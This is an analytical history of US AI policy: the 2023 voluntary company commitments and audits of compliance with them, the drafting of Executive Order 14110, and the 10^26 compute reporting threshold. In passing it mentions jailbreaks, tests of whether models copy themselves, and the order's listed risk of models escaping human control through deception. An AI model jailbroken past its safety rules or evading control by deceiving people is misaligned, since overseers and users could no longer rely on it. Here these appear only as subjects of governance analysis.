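Critics with differing politics made similar complaints in the week of the announcement. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". She also pointed to recent cuts in their trust and safety teams. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the commitments were "toothless" and that little would change. EPIC, a privacy group, welcomed the administration's effort, but its deputy director told Common Dreams that Congress and federal regulators had to impose enforceable rules.

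The text of the commitments supports much of this criticism. The companies helped to write it, and many of the promises have no measure of success. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the commitments called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies did not have to report progress to the White House. The vague wording would also make it hard for the Federal Trade Commission to prove that a company had deceived the public.

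It is less clear that the companies got the terms they wanted. Phrases such as "work toward" and "as appropriate" favour them, but officials could have written these to get seven competitors to sign on the same day. Without the drafts, nobody outside the talks can tell which terms were concessions. The five commitments with specific duties also include terms that a company writing alone might have left out, such as tests for self-copying and an insider threat programme.

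Officials told Scola that nothing stronger was possible in the time available. This is plausible, because the administration had no law that let it impose the eight commitments, and a formal rule would have taken longer. But it does not explain why the text lacked a reporting date or a named contact in government, which would have taken little time to draft.

The other answer was that the commitments were an interim step before government action. The day before the announcement, an official told reporters that executive action was on the way with "more of a government role", according to The Washington Times (2023). Some outside experts accepted the commitments on those terms. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (CNAS, 2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, called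 them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. Nonnecke's *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) also made a case for them, while acknowledging that it was easy to call them too weak, too vague and too late.

The administration followed the commitments with the executive order, and said in 2024 that the order had built on them. But the commitments did not lead to lasting regulation. Trump revoked the order after less than fifteen months and left the commitments alone.

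### Checks after one year

Journalists made the first attempts to check compliance in the summer of 2024. *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information, outside reporting of flaws and public reports. These findings relied heavily on short answers from the companies. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* also summarises the article and adds that it wasn't clear what the commitments had changed.

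Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in an AI newsletter, relied more on outside experts. Its writer disclosed that their partner worked at Google DeepMind. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses the safety efforts of AI companies, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments but often weakly. His best example was the bounty commitment:

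- OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models.
- Google, Microsoft and Meta ran programmes that met the wording but left out important problems, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules.

Stein-Perlman thought the wording so loose that even a bounty with many exclusions arguably complied.

He also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, although the red-teaming commitment names that risk. Meta told Transformer that it did not test for this specifically but did test whether its models could carry out cyber attacks by themselves, which might be an earlier stage of the same ability. The evidence on Microsoft is weaker, since it may have run tests without publishing them. Grant Fergusson of EPIC had the same difficulty with every company that claimed thorough red-teaming, because outsiders knew neither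 the results nor exactly what the companies had tested for.

Testing before release could also be rushed. Transformer cited a *Washington Post* report in which one unnamed person from OpenAI said that the company had put its GPT-4o model through internal safety testing in one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. Even if this is true, OpenAI may not have broken the commitment, because the text sets no minimum length for testing.

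Several people who spoke to Transformer still thought the commitments were useful as a quick first step that let policymakers see how possible rules might work. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, said that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, was more critical in *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*, from the university's School of Information. She acknowledged some good practices in how companies treated their own products but said that they were far from good governance or protecting people's rights more generally.

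### How the 2025 study scored the companies

Wang and colleagues, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, made the most systematic check of whether the companies kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. For weight security, they asked whether a company had secure practices for storing weights, had an insider threat programme and gave access only to staff who needed it.

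The researchers then looked for evidence in documents that the sixteen companies had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside tests. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The disagreements came largely from ambiguous wording in the commitments and from differences in how much companies published.

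The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 per cent and Microsoft with 73 per cent. Amazon and Meta both scored 67 per cent. Apple was last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent.

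The table gives the results that Wang and colleagues report for each commitment.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
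| AI for society's challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 | 11 or 10 |

The high score for marking content is misleading because many companies got full marks for having no audio or image models to mark. Among the eight that made such models, the average was still about 84 per cent, higher than for any other commitment. Six of them helped run an industry group that sets standards for recording where a file came from. Ng's test therefore went fairly well by this measure, with Apple the main exception. But the indicators record whether companies adopted tools, not how often a label survives copying or editing.

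The two figures for weight security come from an inconsistency in the paper. In their summary, Wang and colleagues list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, but in their detailed table they give it full marks. This accounts for the difference between 17 and 23 per cent. Weight security ranks last either way, and the overall average changes by less than one percentage point. Apart from Palantir in the disputed entry, only Anthropic got the point for an insider threat programme. OpenAI and Microsoft both described access controls and a secure environment for handling models.

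The companies scored low on red-teaming, even though the leading ones supposedly did it before the commitments. Six of the seven original signatories showed evidence of internal red-teaming, but only Nvidia did among the nine that joined later. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published tests that covered every risk on the White House's list. In their public reporting, all sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also promotes the models, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations.

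On information sharing, all sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up within NIST after the commitments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute examine their models.

### What a score based on public documents can miss

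A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reports, and Wang and colleagues accept that some may have complied without saying so. This matters most for weight security, where publishing too much about defences could help a thief. But each weight security indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was evidently possible. Silence about bounties is harder to excuse, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has good reason to tell them about the reward.

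A positive score can overstate what a company did. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even when the company's other actions worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with organisations that fight child abuse, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. A yes-or-no score also treats a few days of red-teaming the same as several months. Such scoring may explain why OpenAI received both points for bounties at the end of 2024, a few months after Stein-Perlman had criticised its programme for excluding problems with its models, though the company could also have changed the programme in between.

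The companies' own claims were not reliable enough to fill the gaps. Meta said it met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting and gave no points for information sharing when anyone could read the material. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic did better by keeping a web page that listed what it had done on each commitment, which at least made its claims easier to check.

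The overall average also depends on how the researchers divided the commitments into indicators. Public reporting accounted for seven of the 30 indicators and bounties for only two, which favoured companies that published a lot. Weighting the eight commitments equally lowers the average from 53 to 49 per cent. The researchers also scored flagship models, which fits the September wording better than the July clause. Under that clause, a company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could have released it without having to test it. Some low scores may therefore concern models that the company's promise did not cover.

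None of these checks can show how much the commitments changed company behavior. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023, and they suspect that the original signatories did better because their business practices already fit the text. All six Frontier Model Forum members scored higher than the other ten companies, but they were also among the largest developers, with the most staff for testing and publication. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did for each item and whether they would have done it anyway.

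## How was Executive Order 14110 drafted?

Bruce Reed ran the work on Executive Order 14110 from the spring of 2023 until Biden signed it on 30 October. The public record contains a fair amount about his meetings and the president's last review of the text, but very little about who wrote which clause. Much of that record comes from Reed, Zients and Buchanan, who all had reason to be proud of the result.

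### The Roosevelt Room meetings

Reed chaired a meeting on AI three times a week in the Roosevelt Room, across the hall from the Oval Office. The regulars were Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; Arati Prabhakar of OSTP; Lael Brainard, who directed the National Economic Council; and Shuwanza Goff, who handled relations with Congress. Gina Raimondo of the Commerce Department sometimes attended. Scola's profile of Reed in *Politico Magazine* is the only source for the room and the list of regulars.

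MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI* quotes a White House announcement of 20 June that called the people at the regular AI meetings "principals", meaning the heads of offices, not their staff. An Associated Press report of the same day, in Fortune (2023), said that Zients's office was preparing federal actions for the coming weeks. The companies made their commitments a month later, but the order took more than four months. Either the drafting ran late or officials had smaller actions in mind in June.

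Reed later described his working routine to the House Oversight Committee, which was investigating whether Biden's staff had hidden his decline and acted without his authority. The committee did not ask about Executive Order 14110. In *Interview of: Bruce Reed* (2025), he said that he met with someone from every White House policy council once a week, dealt with domestic and economic policy, and mostly stayed out of national security meetings. The AI order covered all three fields. Sullivan's place in the Roosevelt Room was important because Reed's usual meetings would not have brought him the NSC staff's views on weapons and China.

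Zients had a different kind of experience. He told the same committee, in *Interview of: Jeffrey Zients* (2025), that he had spent three months helping repair the HealthCare.gov website under President Barack Obama and had led Biden's Covid response before becoming chief of staff. These jobs required no knowledge of AI, but they involved getting a slow government to deliver quickly, which may help explain why the order was largely a list of tasks with deadlines.

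### Buchanan and the drafting staff

When Ben Buchanan became special adviser on AI in June 2023, he brought the chief of staff's office his experience taking the chip export controls through the interagency process.

In a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), Buchanan called Elizabeth Kelly "a key partner in the executive order". Kelly had worked on it from the National Economic Council. By then she was running the government's AI Safety Institute, and Buchanan was praising her appointment, so he had a reason to be generous. He did not say which parts of the order she worked on. Still, this firsthand account from a colleague suggests that staff from the security and economic sides of the White House worked on the order together.

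At an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, one speaker complained that the order and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights seemed to come from a different administration than the national security memorandum on AI that Biden issued in October 2024. Buchanan, who spoke later, replied that the same people had written them (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, transcript, 2024).

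The claim cannot be literally true of the Blueprint, because in the same answer Buchanan credited the Blueprint to Alondra Nelson and her team at OSTP, and Nelson had left the White House months before the order took shape. The claim is more plausible for the order and the memorandum, since Buchanan worked on both. However, an official defending the consistency of his own work would also say this.

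Some draft language may also have come from outside the White House, including from researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation. The budget office and the Justice Department presumably cleared the text in the usual way, though neither Reed nor Buchanan described that stage.

### Public comments, invited guests and the cabinet

In May 2023 OSTP asked the public for written comments on national priorities for AI, as a first step towards a national AI strategy. The comment period ran into July. By then, Reed's group had been meeting for months and officials were already preparing executive action. The comments could have affected the order's details, but they are unlikely to have determined what it was about.

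Invited guests had more direct access. The Associated Press named three people whom Biden was to meet in San Francisco on 20 June: Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. The White House presented the meeting as a chance to hear from people outside the industry, but two of the three had ties to Reed, who had helped to set up Harris's organisation and had advised Steyer's. Reed now leads AI work at Common Sense Media, which credited him in its announcement, *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, with leading the policy effort behind both the commitments and the order. Common Sense Media had reason to praise its new hire, but the claim agrees with press reports from 2023.

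The cabinet discussed AI twice before the order, but Reed's testimony gives a reason to doubt that it drafted the order collectively. He told the House committee that cabinet meetings under Clinton, Obama and Biden were "not decision-making meetings". Staff arranged the speakers beforehand, and there was no time for a real exchange. The departments more likely influenced the order through Raimondo's visits to the Roosevelt Room and through comments on drafts.

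### Three sets of concerns

The people involved worried about different things. Security officials were concerned with China, weapons and cyber attacks. Economic officials did not want to burden world-leading companies. Civil rights and labour groups feared that talk of future catastrophes would distract the government from systems that were already harming people.

The pressure from civil rights groups is the best documented of the three. In its account of the signing, the Associated Press reported that labour and civil rights groups allied with the Democrats had pressed the White House hard to deal with AI's real-world harms (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). The American Civil Liberties Union was among the groups that met officials. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former OSTP official, told the reporters that one of the hardest problems inside the government was what to do about AI in law enforcement,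 including at the border, and gave facial recognition and drones as examples.

The economic officials' caution is harder to document, because no detailed account of their arguments in the meetings has come out. The best evidence is how Buchanan later described the policy. He told the CSIS audience that the administration had tried to take "a light touch on AI, including in the executive order", and he told the Washington AI Network that it did not want to unduly limit the technology's potential.

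Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quoted Politico's judgement that the order's vast scale suggested an attempt to "paper over the growing tension between Washington's rival AI factions", some of them influential among Democrats. Politico also noted that both the technology industry and its critics supported the order. The order's structure fits this reading, since it opens with eight principles and then gives each its own section, in the same sequence.

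| Principle | Section | Example of what the order required |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 4 | NIST guidelines for testing AI systems |
| Innovation and competition | 5 | A pilot programme giving researchers access to computing power |
| Support for workers | 6 | Labor Department principles for employers that use AI |
| Equity and civil rights | 7 | A Justice Department report on AI in criminal justice |
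| Protection of consumers | 8 | A Health Department plan for AI in health care |
| Privacy and civil liberties | 9 | A review of personal data that agencies buy from companies |
| The government's own use of AI | 10 | A chief AI officer in each major agency |
| American leadership abroad | 11 | State Department work with allies on common approaches to AI |

The list included every group's concern, but some sections were stronger than others. The safety section contained the reporting requirements for AI developers. According to the official who briefed reporters before the signing, safety and security tasks also had the earliest deadlines. For the private sector, the civil rights section relied mainly on existing law, new guidance and studies. Buchanan summed up this approach in his podcast interview, saying that what was illegal before AI was still illegal with it.

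Civil rights advocates gained more from the section on the government's own use of AI. It directed the Office of Management and Budget to set minimum practices that agencies had to follow when using AI in ways that affect people's rights or safety. Some of these practices had to come from the Blueprint, which had no legal force itself.

But those instructions did not apply to national security systems, which the order left to a separate memorandum. The national security adviser and Reed were to guide that memorandum through the interagency process. Security officials therefore kept military and intelligence uses out of the civil rights rules, at least temporarily. Buchanan said at CSIS that the order contained some national security material, "but not a ton".

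Officials postponed other difficult questions by asking for reports, which allowed the White House to issue the order without settling them first. The attorney general had 365 days to report on AI in policing, sentencing and the rest of the criminal justice system, the area Venkatasubramanian had singled out. The Commerce Department had 270 days to consult the public and report on models whose weights anyone can download, which some people saw as a source of open research and others as a security risk. The reports would arrive shortly before or after the 2024 election, when the administration would have little time left to act on them.

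Buchanan denied that there was any deep conflict between safety and growth. He argued that "you can go faster when you go safer", citing early railways, where accidents were common until companies and the government agreed on safety standards that let trains run both faster and more safely. The example is a poor fit for the voluntary approach he was defending, because Congress eventually made power brakes on trains compulsory. His argument gave officials with different priorities a reason to support the same text, but it left open what they should do if a safety rule slowed a company down.

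### What Biden did

Biden reviewed the text with his aides in the Oval Office on Thursday 26 October, four days before he signed it. Boak and O'Brien reported that the meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, on a day when he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas. They wrote that he met his aides to "review and finalize" the order, but did not report any change he made.

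Reed's testimony describes the normal route for such decisions. The staff secretary gave Biden a binder of memos, which Reed called the decision book, on subjects that included executive orders. Biden accepted, rejected or amended the recommendation in each memo, and the signed memos went back to the staff secretary. If the AI order followed the same route, it received a long discussion as well as a memo. Axios' *Inside Jeff Zient's zen White House* (2023) reported in March that presentations to Biden under Zients aimed for a decision and could be as short as two minutes, though the president could spend longer on a subject if he wished.

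However, the length of the meeting is not strong evidence of special interest. Reed told the committee that briefings often overran because Biden questioned aides until they reached the limits of their knowledge, to find out whether he could trust their advice. Reed had a reason to say this in 2025, since the committee was asking whether Biden had been fit to make his own decisions. But his account is consistent with the 2023 report, published before the investigation began.

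One of Biden's personal contributions was to push for speed. Zients told the Associated Press that Biden had instructed his staff to move as fast as the technology or faster, and not "at a normal government pace". Buchanan used nearly the same words the following year and attributed them to both the president and Zients. The phrase may have become a standard White House line by then, so the two accounts do not fully corroborate each other.

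Biden's other contribution was the priority he gave to labelling AI-generated content. According to Boak and O'Brien, he had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He worried about older people receiving calls from fraudsters who sounded like their relatives. This account does not come only from aides, since Biden also spoke in public about a fake video of himself. Buchanan remembered him doing so at the signing.

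Labelling was the president's clearest personal concern, but it became one of the order's slowest sets of tasks. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on the available methods, then 180 days to write guidance, and the budget office had a further 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. If each office used all its time, the last step would fall 600 days after the signing, in June 2025, five months after the end of Biden's term. None of the three steps required private companies to label anything. Some of this caution may have been sensible, because the labelling methods were immature.

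Reed also told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, during a stay at Camp David. He said that Biden might already have been concerned about AI, and that the film gave him more to worry about. The work had begun in the spring, before the film came out in July, though people sometimes cite the film as an explanation for the order.

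### What Harris and Obama did

Kamala Harris's role was mostly public. Her roundtables with civil rights and labour leaders gave the groups that most feared being ignored access to a senior official. Alabama Public Radio's *Biden's legacy on AI policy* (2024) counted these roundtables among the administration's main steps on AI. She was also due to attend the British summit on AI safety that week. None of these accounts credits her with a particular provision. She may have influenced the text, but the evidence is more about access than drafting.

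Barack Obama's part became public in the days after the signing. NBC News reported that Biden had asked for his predecessor's help, and other outlets summarised or confirmed the story:

- In The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*, a summary of the NBC report, aides to both men said that Obama had held video meetings with West Wing staff. They called it the first time Biden had turned to him on a major policy initiative.
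- TheBlaze, a conservative outlet that also relied on NBC, added that the two men had discussed AI by telephone in June and later at a White House lunch. Obama then kept in touch with Zients, Reed and Sullivan.
- Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House’s* (2023) approach to AI reported that both offices had confirmed his involvement. It dated his interest to 2022, when he noticed how quickly AI tools were improving and raised the subject with Biden.

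The strongest claim about Obama's role came from ABC News, where *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cited aides who said that he had helped to draft the policy. Other reports describe calls, meetings and advice, but no clause that he wrote or changed. He was probably an influential adviser with access to the people in charge, and "draft" overstates the evidence. The accounts came from aides to both men, who could all gain from the association because it gave Biden the backing of a popular former president and showed that Obama still mattered.

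The aides also said that Obama had helped prepare companies to let others test their systems before release. That is possible, since the June call came before the July announcement. But the talks with the companies had started in May, so at most he helped with negotiations that others had begun.

### Why an order, and why in October

The White House also wanted legislation. On the day of the July commitments, Zients told Axios (2023) that the administration had to use "every lever of the federal government" and work with Congress on a law. *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (Keegan, 2023) noted that surveys showed broad support for regulating AI and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked members of Congress for regulation in May. But in October Congress was still at an early stage of debating AI safeguards, and an order did not need its vote.

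In an executive order, the White House could use only powers it already had. Buchanan acknowledged in 2024 that the government could not make companies tell the public what data they had trained their models on, and that it lacked some of the powers it might want over the security of AI systems. The Defense Production Act let it demand safety information from developers, but not decide what they could build. *Biden Took the First Step With AI Commitments* (2023), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, argued that Congress should take up the order's whole framework in the following months. Congress did not pass such a law before Biden left office.

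Biden signed the order two days before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England, which allowed Harris to arrive with a completed American policy. Boak and O'Brien reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted to make his country a centre for AI safety, that the European Union was close to finishing its own law after more than two years of work, and that China already had some rules. The officials they quoted did not say they had chosen the date because of the summit, but the sequence of a Thursday review, a Sunday call with reporters and a Monday signing looks like a rush to finish before it.

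The drafting missed the hopes of June but was still quick by federal standards. Nelson, who had left the government by then, said on Alabama Public Radio that one of the administration's legacies was showing that government could move much more quickly on technology. She had served in the administration, but the comparison is fair, since the Blueprint took about a year even though it had to satisfy far fewer offices.

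### Deadlines, the AI Council and the count of finished tasks

An order that instructs dozens of offices can easily fail after it is signed. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence made this point at the time, telling Politico that Washington had struggled to carry out earlier executive orders on AI, according to Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden’s vast new AI order*.

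To get the departments to carry out the order, the drafters relied partly on deadlines, which usually ran from 90 to 365 days, with a few federal hiring tasks due sooner. They also relied on the AI Council, chaired by Reed, who had settled the tasks with the departments and could then press them for results. Buchanan said at CSIS that the government moved much faster when the chief of staff's office, and Zients in particular, cared about something.

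Buchanan said in June 2024 that agencies had met "100 percent of the deliverables on schedule", and the White House reported in July that they had finished the 270-day tasks on time. In December he told CSIS that the work was done and again put the figure at 100 per cent. These figures came from agencies reporting to the White House and from a White House official who had helped write the order.

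Whether the national security memorandum was on time depends on what "on time" means. In June 2024 Buchanan said that it was due at the end of July and that his team could not miss the deadline, which was 26 July. Biden issued it in late October, about three months later, but in December Buchanan listed it among the order's completed tasks. He may have been strictly correct, because the order required officials to submit a proposed memorandum to the president within 270 days and set no date for the president to sign it. Still, a member of the public who compared the two dates would reasonably have thought it late.

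The score also could not cover everything in the order, such as the last step on labelling government content, which was not yet due in December 2024 unless the earlier offices had worked well ahead of schedule. An agency's report counted in full even if it was submitted on the last permitted day and nobody used it. The score is good evidence that the departments took the deadlines seriously, which Ho had doubted they would do. It is much weaker evidence that the order changed how companies or agencies used AI.

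Nearly all the order's deadlines fell before Trump revoked it, so agencies had already produced most of the required reports and guidance. Buchanan predicted in December that the new administration would keep far more of the policy than it dropped, though he expected disagreement over how the domestic agencies should deal with AI.

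## What did the compute reporting threshold require, and where did it come from?

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government on AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It was the order's heaviest demand on private developers, but it gave no official the power to approve, delay or ban a model. Researchers had published the idea of a compute threshold months before Biden signed the order. Neither the order nor the Commerce Department, which had to enforce the requirement, explained why the threshold was 10^26.

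### Who had to report, and what

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting requirement. It applied to companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its design and partly by its abilities. Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and works across a wide range of subjects. It also performs well, or could with easy changes perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

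- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against many kinds of target
- escaping human control through deception

A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching these abilities.

Companies had to give the government three kinds of information and keep it up to date. They had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how the company protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response.

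The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, a company had to report only the tests it had already chosen to run in four areas: helping terrorists and other non-state groups get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to affect real or virtual events, and self-replication. These closely match the risks in the red-teaming commitment of July 2023, except that the order left out bias. For companies that had signed in July, this part of the order mostly added a duty to show the government the results of tests they had promised to run.

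A separate rule required companies, individuals and other organisations to report the location and total computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. A computing cluster is a group of machines that work together on one job.

The order also used the 10^26 figure in a planned rule for American cloud-computing firms. They would have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a model above that threshold on one of the largest clusters, because such a model might help with cyberattacks.

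### The interim thresholds

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply before a model exists, so the order told Commerce to set technical conditions that a company could check in advance. Until Commerce did so, the following conditions applied.

| What a company had to report | Interim threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI models | More than 10^26 operations in training | None |
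| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | None |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second | One data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

Commerce had to update the reporting conditions regularly. It could raise or lower the compute thresholds, or add a measure other than compute, without a new presidential order.

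The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequence data, which records the sequence of units in DNA, RNA or proteins. This lower threshold fitted the order's own definition badly, because a specialist biological model learns from narrow data and may have far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters the definition called for. The interim conditions covered "any model" above the threshold, which suggests that the drafters wanted reports on these models whether or not they met the definition. The drafters did not explain why this threshold was lower, but developers probably need much less compute to build a capable biological model than a general one, and another part of the order singled out biological weapons as a particular concern.

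### How much computing 10^26 operations takes

At its theoretical peak speed, a cluster at the reporting limit would reach the model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training is slower because chips sometimes wait for data from memory or from one another. At a third of its peak speed, the cluster would take about 35 days.

Heim and Koessler (2024), then researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, report in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second in a number format common in AI training. A cluster at the reporting threshold would therefore need about 320,000 A100s.

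The next table applies the same arithmetic to other amounts of compute. The GPT-4 figure is an estimate that *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) cites from another source. OpenAI has not published its own figure.

| Training run | Operations | Time at peak | Time at one-third of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order's main threshold | 10^26 | 11.6 days | 35 days |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 days | 7.6 days |
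| The European Union's threshold | 10^25 | 28 hours | 3.5 days |
| The order's biological threshold | 10^23 | 17 minutes | 50 minutes |

The duties to report models and clusters were independent. A company training a model on a cluster with a third of the reportable capacity, running at a third of its peak speed, could pass 10^26 operations in about 104 days. It would then have had to report the model but not the cluster.

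The main threshold was about four and a half times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, about 16 times that of Meta's Llama-3-70B, released in 2024, and about 26 times that of Anthropic's Claude 2. Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would need a little over a year to get from GPT-4 to the threshold. The drafters had set the threshold above every model with a known estimate, but low enough for the next generation to reach.

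### Published proposals for a compute threshold

Some NSC staff had thought about AI policy in terms of compute since their work on chip exports. By the summer of 2023, researchers outside government had published proposals for regulators to use compute to identify the riskiest models.

The best-known proposal came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in the same month as the company commitments. They wanted the government to set safety standards for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Developers would have to register and report, so that regulators could see what was coming. Their case for acting early ran as follows:

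1. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development, and even the developer may fail to notice them.
2. Existing models did not yet seem to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety.
3. Nobody could reliably predict which model would be the first to have them, and existing models were already very capable.
4. Regulators should therefore assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous.
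5. A first way to identify those models was to look for ones trained with "some very large amount of computational resources".

This reasoning leads almost directly to a reporting threshold just above GPT-4. The definition contained no figure, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that it was not precise enough for a regulation. In an appendix, they discussed how a regulator might write a better one. They warned that compute alone would not be enough to identify leading models for long, because better data and new algorithms can also produce them.

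Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed a post at an AI company or its research arm: four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI. Three of these eight were among the six lead authors. A ninth author, from Harvard, had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The paper stated that authorship did not imply that an author or their employer endorsed every claim in it.

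These authors had a stake in the subject, though it is not obvious whether it made them favor or oppose a compute threshold. A threshold would apply first to the companies that employed them, but those companies could also handle the paperwork more easily than a smaller rival that reached the same scale later.

The paper shows that the idea was available to the White House while officials were drafting the order, but not that they took it from there. The registration proposal closely resembles section 4.2, but officials could have gotten the idea elsewhere, including from their own staff or from the outside researchers, some of them at RAND, who may have supplied draft language.

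Another proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which Heim co-wrote, appeared in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. It would have required cloud firms to check who was buying very large amounts of computing power, much as banks check their customers. It suggested an initial threshold at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2. The threshold for the order's own cloud rule was several times higher.

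The European Union also chose a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. Heim and Koessler note that an early draft of a Chinese AI law also listed training compute among its criteria for "critical AI".

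Researchers have not agreed on a threshold since the order. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. Two of these would ban training above 10^27 operations and regulate it above 10^25, while another would ban it above 10^24 and regulate it from 10^22. One proposal would prohibit clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, a capacity that the order only required owners to report. These figures serve different purposes, so they can't be compared exactly with the order's, but they suggest that no calculation of risk gives one correct threshold.

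### Why the line was above existing models

The threshold was high. Nearly a year after the order was signed, Commerce wrote in a proposed rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The statement appeared in a passage about the effect on small businesses and does not explain why the threshold was chosen.

The reasons have to be inferred from officials' other statements and actions. The closest parallel is the July commitments, most of which also exempted existing products. Officials who had just negotiated that exemption may have carried it into the order. This would also have been convenient, because companies would not have to report on products they had already released and tested under their own rules.

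The administration likely also set the threshold above existing models to avoid burdening the industry, an approach Buchanan later called a "light touch". In the order, it promised to address the risks of AI "without unduly reducing its benefits". The higher threshold kept the number of affected companies small and gave them time to prepare.

Officials may also have accepted the argument that the danger would come from the next generation of models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on Heim and Koessler, describes three places to set a threshold. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious but may create needless work. A threshold at the frontier covers models that may already be dangerous. One above the frontier covers models with new abilities that are hard to predict. The order set its threshold above the frontier, and its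 drafters could have defended this as a way to watch for unexpected abilities.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the number arbitrary. That is fair in that 10^26 is a round figure and nobody has shown that risk rises sharply there, but the same is true of most numerical limits. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for a California working group, compare a compute threshold to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which has no special advantage over 66. The more useful criticism is that the administration published no reasoning, so later officials had no stated purpose to help them judge whether to change the threshold.

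### The Defense Production Act

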